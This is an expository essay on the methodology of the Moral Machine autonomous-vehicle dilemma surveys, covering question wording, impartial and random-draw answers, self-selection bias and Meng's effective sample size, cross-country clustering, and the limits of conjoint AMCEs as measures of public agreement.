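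However, the flaw only pulls the sliders towards the clicks. It weakens the apparent confirmation on age and lawful crossing, but it can't explain the result for status, where users ended up in the middle even though their clicks would on average have started the marker on the executives' side. The status result, which counts against the Moral Machine, is therefore the most trustworthy one on the page. Starting the sliders in the middle for a random half of users would have shown how strong the pull was.

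### Ignoring a feature is not yet a decision

Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an answer to all eight questions, including whether the car should stay on course or swerve. It is hard to say how a car would follow that instruction, since it must do one or the other. The same difficulty affects equal treatment of men and women, which 97.9% of respondents chose, because the car must still hit someone.

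Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) later took up this problem in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that "equality" is the wrong word for what people were asking for. They prefer "impartiality" in the philosopher Bernard Gert's sense, in which a choice is impartial if a certain sort of consideration does not influence it. For cars, those considerations are personal features such as age, gender and status. Impartiality therefore only excludes certain grounds for a decision, and a programmer still needs a rule for what the car should do.

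Several rules would be impartial between men and women. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can only save her by swerving into a man. Under a rule of inaction, the car stays on course and kills the woman. A random draw gives each of them an even chance of survival. Under a rule of alternation, the car kills the woman this time and the man in the next such crash. None of these rules depends on anyone's gender, but only the draw gives the two people equal chances. Someone who chose to "treat equally" might have had any of these rules in mind, or no particular rule.

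The rules differ further when the options would kill different numbers of people. In one of Paulo and colleagues' examples, a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course. It can swerve left and kill only the child, or swerve right and kill only the mother. A rule of inaction would kill both for no benefit, and a draw among all three options may do the same. To avoid this, the programmer could combine two rules, first discarding any option that kills more people than another would, then drawing lots between the rest.

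To find out which rules people like, Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants nine short written dilemmas. In three the car could hit a child or an elderly person, in three a doctor or a homeless person, and in three a man or a woman. The first two answers to each dilemma named a victim, and the third stated one of the impartial rules and spelled out the deaths. One version had the car alternate between running over the doctor and running over the homeless person, and it repeated "killing" for each, which addresses the complaint that the word was missing.

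Participants chose the impartial answer 68.08% of the time. They chose it most often when it meant inaction (76.14%), followed by random choice (66.99%) and alternation (61.11%). The rate varied more between dilemmas, from 89.54% for gender and 73.53% for status to 41.17% for age, where the other 58.83% wanted to save the young.

Each of these percentages is based on 306 answers, but they come from only 102 people, who each judged three dilemmas per rule and saw every version. I would trust the order of the dilemmas more than the exact differences between rules, because the gaps between dilemmas are wide and fit earlier results.

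The popularity of inaction among Paulo and colleagues' participants is compatible with staying on course coming last in the Moral Machine's ranking. The ranking measured how much staying on course mattered when age, numbers and other factors also influenced the choice, and it mattered little. Paulo and colleagues' participants could set the personal features aside, and then even a slight reluctance to swerve was enough to decide their answer. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, a trade-press report on a separate study, describes a similar default, with people generally preferring the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop. They were also less likely to revise their judgment after a bad outcome if the car had stayed in its lane than if it had swerved.

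### Leaving it to chance

Other researchers have offered a random draw as the only alternative to choosing a victim. Paulo and colleagues report that De Freitas and Cikara (2021) found people were morally outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, even when they did not favour that group. Cars that chose at random caused less outrage, which De Freitas and Cikara took as a preference for randomness. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people like the draw because it is impartial. The popularity of inaction in their own study supports this, since inaction should have been less popular if people were attracted to chance itself.

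The draw becomes more controversial when one outcome would kill more people. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, asked 389 Americans about an empty self-driving car that must kill either one pedestrian or two. Most, 67.6%, wanted it to kill the one, but 30.6% wanted a draw with even chances. A separate group of 372 read about a hospital algorithm that could send its only available specialist to a patient aged 50 with a 75% chance of survival or to one aged 59 with an 85% chance. Of these, 51.1% chose the draw. Many people seem to accept a draw when they don't know how to rank two lives, and a smaller group accepts one even when it raises the expected number of deaths.

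Bodenschatz and colleagues also tested the choice with real money at a German university. Students first earned an average of €8.70 at a tedious task. One member of each group of four then had to cancel either one other person's pay or two other people's, or leave the decision to a random draw by a computer. Among 50 students making the choice for real, 48% cancelled one person's pay and 46% chose the draw. Among 52 who knew the choice was imaginary, the figures were 55.8% and 34.6%. The groups are too small to establish that real stakes made the draw more popular, but students did choose it when the money was real, so it isn't only a way of dodging a hypothetical question. Those who chose the draw knew that they would learn who had lost the money. When 72 other students rated how moral each decision was, half gave their highest rating to the draw.

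The word "moral" in that rating task matters because people can approve of a random draw without wanting one. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, an online survey of 330 people, found that slightly more respondents said they preferred decisions based on ethical rules, yet respondents judged random decisions the most just. So even when the available answers are the same, how people judge random decisions depends on whether they are asked what they prefer or what is just.

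Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) report robust support for giving passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival in crashes that set one life against many. The support persisted when they added other probabilities to the list of answers. This seems to conflict with the two thirds who would have the empty car kill one pedestrian to save two. The difference may be that the empty car had nobody to protect, whereas choosing equal chances for passengers and pedestrians also expresses the view that a car shouldn't favour the people who bought it.

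### Answers that change the dilemma

The answers added so far are all ways of choosing between the same two deaths. Outside the crash scenes, a third answer can be a different action. For example, the researcher's agent could archive the old files and delete them in a month unless someone objects, which neither "delete" nor "leave alone" describes.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, compared the two kinds of question directly. They assembled 307 dilemmas, about half adapted from film plots and half from situations an AI system might face. Each had two original answers. They then wrote or generated two more, a compromise that kept an important aim from each side and a "reframed" answer that brought in a new principle, a person whom the dilemma had left out, or a different time scale. One pool of participants chose between the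 original two answers, and another chose among all four. Five people judged each dilemma, and the researchers took the most popular answer as the result.

The added answers won about 60% of the dilemmas, with compromises ahead of reframed answers. That is only somewhat more than the half they would have won if people had clicked at random, since two of the four answers were new. There were also only 31 participants across both conditions, and because each condition had different participants, the study can't show which individuals would have switched. Still, the comparison establishes that the original pair often left out the answer that most judges liked best. Compromises did poorly in one category from the film plots, safety and security, where people tended to want a decisive answer. A crash is presumably closer to that category than to a dispute about privacy.

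Choi and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar findings. Guzmán and colleagues (2022) gave 1,745 people dilemmas about war that included compromise options, and 71% chose one at least once. When Di Nucci (2013) added a third option to the standard trolley case, letting the bystander sacrifice himself, people became much less willing to divert the trolley onto someone else. The second result is more troubling for survey designers because the new option changed what people thought of diverting the trolley, as well as attracting those who had been unhappy with the original options. Leaving out an answer can therefore distort the results even for people who would never have chosen it.

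The opposite mistake is to add an answer so agreeable that everyone chooses it. If the researcher let people say that the agent should "respect the user's wishes", probably close to 97.9% would choose that too, and she still wouldn't know whether they think the agent may delete the files.

### Which preferences survive

The table sets the Moral Machine's ranking beside the answers people gave when they could express indifference.

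| Attribute | Two pictures | Three written answers | Sliders, most common position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Among the strongest | Not asked | Save humans |
| More lives over fewer | Among the strongest | Save more | Save more |
| Young over elderly | Among the strongest | Equal treatment, by 77.3% or 61.1% depending on wording | Save the young |
| Lawful over unlawful | Moderate | Equal treatment at first; after rewording, 53.1% spared the lawful | Save the lawful |
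| Higher status over lower | Weaker but clear | Ignore status (84.7% after rewording) | Equality |
| Fit over less fit | Weaker but clear | Ignore fitness (88.8% after rewording) | Equality |
| Women over men | Weaker but clear | Ignore gender (92.6% after rewording) | Equality |

The preference for saving more lives is the most secure of these findings. It held when people had two possible answers, when they had three, when they used sliders, and when the alternative was a random draw. The preference for saving humans over pets is probably secure too, although only the sliders tested it in another format, and users' own clicks set the sliders' starting positions. The preferences for saving women, fit people and people of high status are the least secure. They mostly disappear when people don't have to choose, so it would be wrong to report them as things the public wants a car to do.

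Lawful crossing falls in between. People may hesitate to ignore it because, unlike age or gender, it bears on who caused the danger. Paulo and colleagues make a similar suggestion about jaywalkers and leave it for future research.

Age is the hardest preference to interpret, and it is one of the three that Awad and colleagues identified as possible building blocks for machine ethics. Support for ignoring age fell from 77.3% when the answer was to treat people equally, to 61.1% when the car would kill without regard to personal features, and to 41.17% when the answer named a rule and its victims. The samples differ too much to establish a clear trend, but a decline makes sense. It is easier to agree that a child and an old man matter equally than to choose the answer in which the car runs over the child because she was in its lane. A regulator who wants to know how people will react to an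 age-blind car should pay most attention to questions that name the victims, since news reports of such a crash will include who died.

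## Choosing who answers and comparing countries

Even a well-worded question gives a misleading total if the people who answer it differ from the people the researcher wants to know about. Suppose the researcher with the cluttered folder posts her question on a forum for programmers. She will learn what programmers think an agent may delete, but accountants or teachers could think something very different, and she won't be able to tell that from the answers.

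The Moral Machine's volunteers were a self-selected sample. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it is less of a problem than critics think. Some of their arguments are much better than others.

### Who came to the site

The only information about visitors' backgrounds comes from the one in five who completed the optional survey. About 70% of them were men, and most were young and had been to college. The survey didn't exist for the first four months, so these figures exclude anyone who visited only during that time.

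The people who completed the survey had volunteered twice, first for the dilemmas and then for the personal questions. Awad and colleagues therefore computed the nine preferences for this group alone, and found the same directions and similar sizes as in the full data. This is good reason to think survey takers resembled the other visitors, but it can't show that visitors resembled people who never visited the site.

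The sample's most visible flaw, its surplus of men, has little effect on the results. In Awad and colleagues' regression, men spared female characters about six percentage points less often than women. Increasing women's share of the sample from 30% to 50% would therefore raise the overall rate of sparing female characters by about 1.2 points. Religiosity mattered about as much as gender, and the other surveyed characteristics mattered less.

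Traits that the survey didn't cover are more worrying. Some people enjoy an online game about who should die, but others find it repellent to choose between an executive and a homeless person. Anyone who closed the page for that reason is missing from the data, and probably thinks status should play no part in the choice.

### Why 2.3 million answers can be worth 23

Millions of answers don't make up for unevenness in who gave them. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng explains why in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), where he compares a survey to tasting soup. One spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup has been stirred. Choosing respondents at random is like stirring the soup, and collecting more answers is a poor substitute for it.

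Meng shows that the error in a sample's average is always the product of three things:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that took part, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how much they vary. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part and giving a particular answer. Random selection keeps ρ very close to zero, because a person's opinion has no influence on whether the researcher picks her. When people volunteer instead, their opinions can influence whether they take part.

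Setting this error equal to the error of a simple random sample gives the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would have done as good a job:

n_eff = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

For the Moral Machine, an illustrative calculation runs as follows:

1. Suppose the population of interest is four billion people. With 2.3 million respondents, f is 0.000575, and f/(1 − f) is almost exactly the same.
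2. Assume a correlation of 0.005 between taking part and the answer. Then 1/ρ² is 40,000.
3. Multiplying 0.000575 by 40,000 gives 23.

On these assumptions, 23 people chosen at random would have been as informative as all 2.3 million visitors.

The correlation of 0.005 is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure for the Moral Machine. Meng found a correlation of about that size in a large survey that asked Americans whether they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. He could calculate it because the election showed Trump's actual share of the vote. The correlation can't be calculated from the sample alone, since everyone in it took part, and the Moral Machine has no equivalent of an election result to show what four billion people think about when a car should swerve.

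A correlation as small as 0.005 is easier to judge when translated into behaviour. The table shows what three assumed correlations would mean for a survey of the Moral Machine's size if half the population would answer yes to a question and half would answer no.

| Assumed correlation | How much likelier people on the "yes" side are to take part | "Yes" share the survey would report | Effective sample size |
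|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 53% | 60.4% | 23 |
| 0.001 | 9% | 52.1% | 575 |
| 0.0001 | 0.8% | 50.2% | about 57,500 |

In the top row, the survey is wrong by more than ten percentage points, although the standard formula for a random sample would give a margin of error below a tenth of a point. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

The table also shows that a correlation of 0.005 is a severe assumption for the Moral Machine. In Meng's example, 2.3 million Americans made up 1% of eligible voters, and the same correlation made their answers only about as informative as a random sample of 400 people. At that share, the correlation reaches 0.005 if one side is about 10% more willing to respond. The Moral Machine reached a smaller share of people, so one side would have to be 50% more likely to visit. A reader who finds that implausible can use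 the middle row, but even there millions of answers are only as informative as a few hundred from a random sample.

The same problem also occurs outside elections. In 2021 Bradley, Meng and colleagues reported that large, unrepresentative surveys had significantly overestimated COVID-19 vaccination in the United States.

Self-selection could easily account for the weakest of the nine preferences, but it is unlikely to have created the strongest. Meng's formula applies to simple averages, while the Moral Machine's scores are differences between two averages, but the same reasoning gives a rough test. Visitors spared the younger group in about three out of four choices. If each person always chose the same way and the world were evenly split on age, people who favour the young would have to be about three times as likely to visit the site as people who favour the old, which is hard to believe.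 On swerving, visitors let the car stay on course in 53 out of 100 choices. Under the same assumptions, a 13% difference in willingness to visit could have produced that result.

### Reweighting the answers

Post-stratification corrects a sample in which some groups are too large and others too small. Suppose 700 men and 300 women answer the question about the folder, and 40% of the men and 60% of the women say that the agent may delete the files, which is 46% of the sample. If women make up half the population, the researcher weights each man's answer by 0.71 and each woman's by 1.67, and the estimate rises to 50%.

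Awad and colleagues tried reweighting the American answers to match the US population. They sorted the American respondents into 300 cells by age (six levels), gender (two), income (five) and education (five). They then weighted each cell's answers by its share of the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey with 15 million records, divided by its share of the Moral Machine's American respondents. The Moral Machine had respondents in 280 of the cells, and the 20 empty ones held less than 4% of the people in the census data.

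Only the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed much. The five strongest preferences stayed in the same order and were nearly the same size. This is the paper's best evidence that the sample's demographic imbalance did not produce the main results, at least in the United States.

The method assumes that people who took part think like people in the same cell who did not, which Awad and colleagues call "a strong assumption". Probably few women of about 60 with low incomes and no college education visited the site, and reweighting counts the answers of those few many times over. But women who played a viral game about car crashes and then filled in a questionnaire may be quite unlike women in the same cell who did not. In Meng's terms, reweighting can remove the part of the correlation that comes from age, gender, income and education, but not the part that comes from curiosity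 about technology or distaste for the exercise.

Reweighting also requires choosing a population to match, and for the worldwide figures the choice is not obvious. Awad and colleagues describe three options. They could leave countries in proportion to their visitors, which favours the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. They could count every country equally, which would give Luxembourg as much influence as India. Or they could weight countries by population, which would let China and India largely determine the result. They consider each option "both justifiable and open to criticism", and they use the first. The worldwide ranking is therefore an average over the site's visitors, whose mix matches no actual population.

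### Are early adopters the right people to ask?

Awad and colleagues justify surveying whoever visited the site by treating these visitors as a sample of the "population of interest". They argue that people who are online, comfortable with technology and curious about driverless cars are the most likely to have formed an opinion and to adopt the cars first.

This defence fits badly with their reason for running the study, which was that the wider public, not only car buyers, has to accept the cars. The elderly pedestrians in the dilemmas have as much at stake as the passengers, but few elderly people answered.

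The claim is also weaker than it needed to be. The optional survey included a question about buying a self-driving car, but Awad and colleagues left the answers out of the paper, so readers cannot tell whether visitors were likely buyers.

Elsewhere in the same supplement, Awad and colleagues treat early adopters as a source of bias. Visitors from countries with high economic inequality showed a stronger preference for saving people of high status. One explanation they offer is that well-off people, who are more likely to be early adopters, are overrepresented in the sample, especially in unequal countries. They warn that cars following such preferences would "protect their wealthy owners at the expense of others". If this is a real risk, it is a strong reason not to treat early adopters as the relevant public.

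They also defend the sample as less biased than those in most psychology and economics experiments. That may well be right, since those experiments often rely on students. But a psychologist testing whether a change of wording alters people's answers can often use students, because she is comparing two groups of them. Someone measuring what the public expects also needs an accurate estimate of how common each answer is.

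They also say that testing nine attributes on representative samples in hundreds of countries would "verge into the impossible". But they could have taken random samples in one or two countries. Asking a thousand randomly chosen Americans the same 13 dilemmas would have shown how far the volunteers' answers differed from the public's, and Meng recommends giving small, high-quality samples far more weight than their size suggests. Bigman and Gray's nationally matched samples cannot show this, because both the questions and the respondents were different.

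Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not take their data as the final word on what societies prefer, and they hope that governments will hold their own public consultations.

### How the countries fell into three groups

The comparison between countries produced the study's best-known map, with a Western, an Eastern and a Southern group. Awad and colleagues arrived at it in six steps:

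1. They worked out each visitor's country from the internet address of the computer or phone. A German student in Singapore would have counted as Singaporean.
2. They kept the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents. The smallest had 101.
3. For each country they computed nine scores, one for each preference.
4. They standardised the scores. For each preference, they subtracted the average of all the countries from each country's score and divided the result by the standard deviation. A standardised score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average country.
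5. They measured how far apart every two countries were by combining the gaps on all nine scores into a single distance.
6. They ran hierarchical clustering. Every country starts as its own group, and the program repeatedly merges two groups, choosing the pair whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. The result is a family tree of countries.

The tree has three large branches near the top. The Western branch contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern branch includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern branch combines Latin America with France and some territories once under French rule.

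The grouping of French-related countries raised the suspicion that the site's language had created the groups. Awad and colleagues checked this by using only the choices people made from the pictures, without opening the written description. The same branches appeared with small changes, mostly among the French-related countries. Spain is also grouped with its European neighbours rather than with Spanish-speaking Latin America, which suggests that a shared language is not enough to put countries in the same group.

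### What standardising does to small differences

Standardising stops the scores that vary most from dominating the distances between countries. Scores for sparing humans over pets run from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, but those for staying on course run only from about 0 to 0.1, so without standardising, staying on course would barely count.

The cost is that a tiny difference can end up looking as large as a big one. The table shows three invented countries.

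| Country | Staying on course | Standardised | Humans over pets | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | −1.22 | 0.40 | −1.22 |
| B | 0.06 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| C | 0.07 | +1.22 | 0.70 | +1.22 |

After standardising, A and C are equally far apart on both preferences, so a difference of 1 choice in 100 counts as much as a difference of 15. People in A save the humans 70 times out of 100, compared with 85 times in C. They stay on course 52.5 times out of 100, compared with 53.5 in C.

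The preference for staying on course varies by only about five choices in 100 across all 130 countries. Yet Awad and colleagues give the Western countries' stronger preference for it as an example of the "striking differences" between the three groups.

The Moral Machine's results website uses a different rescaling, which can mislead in a similar way. It gives the country with the weakest preference 0 and the country with the strongest 1. Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more lives and the United States 0.68. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) traced the country scores back to the raw data because they wanted to use them to test AI models. Japan's raw score is 0.374, which means that visitors from Japan saved the larger group in about 69 out of 100 choices, although the website's 0.00 could suggest that they don't care how many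 people die. Ng and Kasneci also found that all 130 countries leaned the same way on three preferences, favoring more lives, the young and people of higher status.

Another weakness Ng and Kasneci found is that a country's rescaled score depends on which other countries are included. The website ranks only 117 countries and does not name the 13 it leaves out. Ng and Kasneci could reproduce its figures for age only by dropping Guernsey and Réunion, two small territories with the highest scores for sparing the young. Including these territories changed the rescaled age scores of the four countries they studied (the United States, China, Japan and Mexico) by up to 0.12, although the answers from those four countries were the same.

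Small samples tend to produce extreme scores by chance. A country with 101 respondents supplies only about 200 choices about age, because each session had two such dilemmas. If its true score were 0.49, the same as the worldwide score, chance alone could put the measured score between 0.37 and 0.61. An ordinary country could therefore score as high as Réunion, which scored 0.60. The clustering nevertheless gives a country with 101 respondents the same weight as one with 448,125.

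### How firm are the groups?

A clustering program produces groups even from data that have no natural divisions, so Awad and colleagues tested theirs by comparing its merging rule with two other rules and a different clustering method. They used two standard measures of how compact and well separated the groups are. Their rule did well when the number of groups was large, but for small numbers, including the three groups the study is known for, it came first on neither measure. Other reasonable methods might have grouped the countries somewhat differently.

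For the other test, they cut the tree into nine groups and compared these with the nine cultural regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries by their answers to an international survey of values. About 59% of countries belonged to the cultural region that was most common in their group. That was far higher than the share in 1,000 random groupings, so the Moral Machine data do contain information about culture. But about four countries in ten didn't fit. Vietnam and Tunisia were grouped with Britain and the United States, Sri Lanka with Switzerland and Germany, and Brazil with Poland and Russia.

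Awad and colleagues also calculated how far each country's nine scores were from those of the United States, and compared this with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States that draws on the World Values Survey. The correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. Countries culturally closer to the United States tended to answer more like Americans, with many exceptions.

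Awad and colleagues also found that visitors from individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives, and that those from collectivist countries, where respect for older people is more important, had a weaker preference for saving the young. Visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law were more inclined to spare lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers, but this effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law went with a 3.4 percentage point increase in sparing lawful pedestrians.

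Awad and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that the data are reliable despite the self-selected sample. The argument has some force, since random noise would not correlate with cultural differences. But the correlations are much better evidence for the differences between countries than for the scores themselves. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 50% in another favour some rule, and that support among volunteers is ten percentage points higher than the national figure in both. The survey results would be 70% and 60%. Both percentages would be wrong, but the gap between the countries would be right and would still correlate with culture.

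Even the differences between countries are reliable only if self-selection works the same way everywhere, which is doubtful. The site was only in English for its first months, so early visitors from Brazil or Japan had to be able to use an English website. In poorer countries, the people with the time and internet connection to take part may also be an unusually well-off minority. Some of the apparent effect of a country's wealth or institutions could then come from differences in who took part. Neighbouring countries such as Norway and Denmark also share much of their history, so 130 countries provide less evidence than 130 unrelated cases would.

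### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

A later study from the same website shows more clearly which comparisons remain valid when the sample is skewed. From June 2017 the site had a "Classic" mode with three versions of the original trolley problem. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people from countries with at least 200 participants each. The question was always "What should the man in blue do?"

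Switch is the standard case with the lever, and Footbridge is the variant with the heavy man. In Loop, the side track leads back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. Across the 42 countries, an average of 81% of participants chose to sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country.

The participants were no more representative than before. Of the roughly 20,000 who completed a survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. This probably affected the Footbridge result. Awad had written in his thesis that most people would not push the man, but 51% of these participants would. Awad and colleagues mention two possible reasons. Acceptance of such sacrifices has been rising for decades and is higher among people born after 1990, and other features of the sample may have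 raised the figure. The result is therefore a poor estimate of what the general public thinks.

The order of the three versions by support for the sacrifice is much more reliable, because other samples also support it. Awad and colleagues cite a survey with random samples of 1,000 people that found more support for the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop in the United States, China and Russia. Another project had compared all three versions in 19 countries, and the results mostly agreed. No comparable evidence exists for the Moral Machine's nine preferences.

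The study also handles countries with few participants better. Awad and colleagues plotted the gap between two versions of the dilemma against each country's number of participants. For Switch and Loop, the gap varied a good deal among countries with few participants and hardly at all among those with many, as happens when most of the variation is luck. For Loop and Footbridge, the differences between countries grew with sample size, which points to a real difference in culture. The same plot for each of the nine preferences would help readers judge how much of the three-group map is noise.

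In the trolley problems, Americans were among the Western participants most willing to sacrifice one person, while people in China and Japan were among the least willing in Asia. Studies that compare only these countries therefore exaggerate the difference between East and West. This also matters for the earlier correlation of 0.49, which measured every country's distance from the United States, an extreme reference point at least on this question.

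Awad and colleagues tried to explain the differences by relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Where it is low, a lost friend is hard to replace, so people may avoid opinions that make them seem untrustworthy, such as support for sacrificing someone. Across the 23 countries with data, support for the sacrifice tended to be higher where relational mobility was higher, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. A few Asian countries accounted for most of this pattern. Rahwan said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

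Claessens and colleagues later challenged the explanation. The title of Awad and colleagues' reply suggests that perhaps only the footbridge sacrifice sends a negative social signal. If so, fear of seeming untrustworthy could explain why people in some countries refuse to push the man, but not why the correlation was just as strong for pulling a switch.

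## Computing preferences and measuring agreement

The Moral Machine recorded 39.61 million choices, each between two whole scenes. Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis to turn these choices into nine numbers, one per attribute. This survey method varies several attributes at once and estimates how much each one matters from people's choices. Market researchers have long used it for products. For example, if people make enough choices between flats that differ in rent, size and distance from work, a researcher can estimate what an extra room is worth to them without asking.

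Each of the nine numbers is an average marginal component effect, or AMCE. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced this measure in 2014, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. It is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) puts it, holding the other attributes fixed and then averaging over them. For age, the formula is:

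AMCE = Σ (share who spare a young group in situation s − share who spare an elderly group in situation s) × weight of situation s

The situation is everything else about the scene, such as where the group is and whether it is crossing legally. Suppose the only other thing that varies is which group is on the crossing and which is in the car. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Where the group is | Visitors who spare it if it is young | Visitors who spare it if it is elderly | Difference |
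|---|---|---|---|
| On the crossing | 80% | 32% | 48 points |
| In the car | 68% | 20% | 48 points |

The AMCE is 0.48. It compares young and elderly groups in the same place, so it excludes visitors' sympathy for pedestrians. If the site had always put the young on the crossing and the elderly in the car, the only available figures would have been 80% and 20%. Using their 60-point difference as the effect of age would have overstated it by 12 points, which came from the young being pedestrians.

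Awad and colleagues turned every decision into two rows of data, one per group, with a 1 if the visitor spared the group and a 0 if not. They ran a simple linear regression of that number on the attribute being compared. With only two kinds of group, the slope is the difference in how often visitors spared each kind. The two rows from one decision are always opposites, and one visitor's answers tend to resemble each other, so they adjusted the standard errors for both. Passengers can't jaywalk, so they compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenes without crossing signals. They also chose the direction of each comparison so that all nine results came out positive.

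For age, the result was 0.49, with a standard error of 0.0008. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, and visitors always spared exactly one, so the shares of choices sparing each group add up to 1 and differ by 0.49. Visitors therefore spared the young in 74.5% of choices and the elderly in 25.5%.

This conversion works only because the two groups were always opposites. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (2019) explains that, in general, an AMCE measures how much a feature raises or lowers support relative to a baseline. A rise of ten points could therefore be from 10% to 20% or from 80% to 90%. For this reason, some researchers prefer to report marginal means, the share of times people choose an option that has a given feature. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which 14,239 people each judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating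 AI, reports marginal means in its main text and AMCEs in a supplement. The marginal mean for the young in the Moral Machine is 0.745.

### The assumptions and how the authors tested them

An AMCE is trustworthy only if people's answers don't depend on the dilemmas they have already seen. For example, a visitor who had just sacrificed three children might try to make up for it in the next dilemma. The order of the dilemmas was random, so Awad and colleagues could compute all the AMCEs separately for each position from first to thirteenth. The results were very similar across positions, and none changed direction.

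This is a fairly strong test, because nothing comes before the first dilemma of a first session. But it only concerns averages, so the AMCE could stay the same if some visitors grew kinder to the elderly as they went on and others grew harsher. The later positions also exclude any visitors who had already left. Awad and colleagues say that their design tests this assumption only "partially".

Answers also must not depend on which picture is on the left. The site switched the sides at random, and the results for left-hand and right-hand pictures differed little. On phones, where only one picture fits on the screen, the comparison was between the picture shown by default and the other one.

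The remaining assumption is that the attributes of each scene are random. The software was built to ensure this but could have had bugs, so Awad and colleagues compared the mix of scenes visitors saw with the intended mix. The two nearly matched, and weighting the answers by either gave almost the same AMCEs.

Awad and colleagues also checked whether the website's layout affected responses. Visitors who opened the written description of a scene responded more strongly to the attributes than those who relied on the pictures. Awad and colleagues conclude that their figures may understate people's preferences, since some visitors may not have recognised the characters. Alternatively, people who read a description may take the whole task more seriously. Phone and desktop users differed somewhat in the size of their preferences but not in the direction.

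These checks support 0.49 as an average of the clicks. The tiny standard error means that another crowd of the same size and kind would produce almost the same average. Neither the checks nor the standard error shows how many people share the preference.

### Why the AMCE doesn't measure agreement

The German Ethics Commission left open whether cars may be programmed to sacrifice a few people to save many. Awad and colleagues comment that "there would be strong public agreement with such programming". Their evidence is an AMCE, and two invented populations show why an AMCE can't establish strong agreement.

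Two populations can have the same average marginal component effect (AMCE) but differ in how much their members disagree. For example, each person in one population might spare the young in three of every four choices, with the choice varying by day or scene. In another, 75 of every 100 people might always spare the young and 25 never do. Both populations spare the young in 75% of choices and the elderly in 25%, so both have an AMCE of 0.50. A regulator who protects children would face consistent opposition from a quarter of the public in the second population, but from no one in the first.

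### When the majority prefers the opposite

With weaker preferences, even the direction of an AMCE can mislead. Suppose the researcher with the cluttered folder shows people pairs of agents that differ in several ways, including whether the supplier keeps a copy of every deleted file on its own servers. In every pair, one agent has this feature and the other doesn't. Of the people she asks, 60% like the idea of a backup, but it matters so little to them that it decides only one pair in five. In the other four they choose on other grounds, which favour each agent equally often. The other 40% don't want the supplier to have their files and always reject the agent that keeps copies. The AMCE is:

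0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.28

The result is clearly negative, although most people like the feature. Reading it as "people don't want backups on the supplier's servers" would misreport the majority's view.

Political scientists have argued about this since Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik raised it as an objection to using AMCEs to study elections. Imai (2020) reproduces their example in *Conjoint Controversy*, a set of conference slides on the dispute. Five voters rank four candidates: a male Republican, a female Republican, a male Democrat and a female Democrat.

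| Rank | Three voters | Two voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male Republican | Female Democrat |
| 2 | Female Republican | Female Republican |
| 3 | Male Democrat | Male Democrat |
| 4 | Female Democrat | Male Republican |

The three voters in the middle column care mostly about party, but within each party they prefer the man. The two in the right-hand column care mostly about gender and put both women ahead of both men. So three of the five voters prefer men, all else being equal.

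If every candidate runs against each of the other three, each can win up to 15 votes, five in each contest. The two men together can therefore win up to 30, as can the two women. The men get 14 votes and the women 16, so the AMCE for being male is 14/30 − 16/30 = −1/15. This is negative even though the majority prefers men, because the two voters with strong views about gender outweigh the three with mild ones.

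In a paper replying with Bansak, the three inventors of the AMCE defend it as the average effect of a feature on a candidate's share of the vote. That is correct in the example, where women average 53.3% of the votes and men 46.7%. Imai sees no disagreement about what the AMCE is, only about which quantity is useful, and says the answer depends on the application.

There is a good case for measuring how strongly people hold their preferences. Nearly everyone might prefer an agent that sorts files by date to one that sorts them by name, but hardly anyone would choose an agent for that reason. Counting the people who prefer each option would make sorting look like a public priority, whereas its AMCE would be close to zero. The AMCE is therefore the better measure for a company that wants to know which version of its agent will sell.

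The researcher with the folder needs to know how many people object to the deletion, regardless of how strongly each of them feels. That number is hard to get from a conjoint experiment because, as Imai points out, randomisation alone isn't enough to estimate the fraction of people who prefer a feature. The estimate also requires a model of their preferences, so it is easier to ask people directly.

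Recent studies have begun to warn readers about this. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), for example, reports both AMCEs and marginal means and states that neither is a majority preference. The warning applies to marginal means because they also average over people with strong and weak views.

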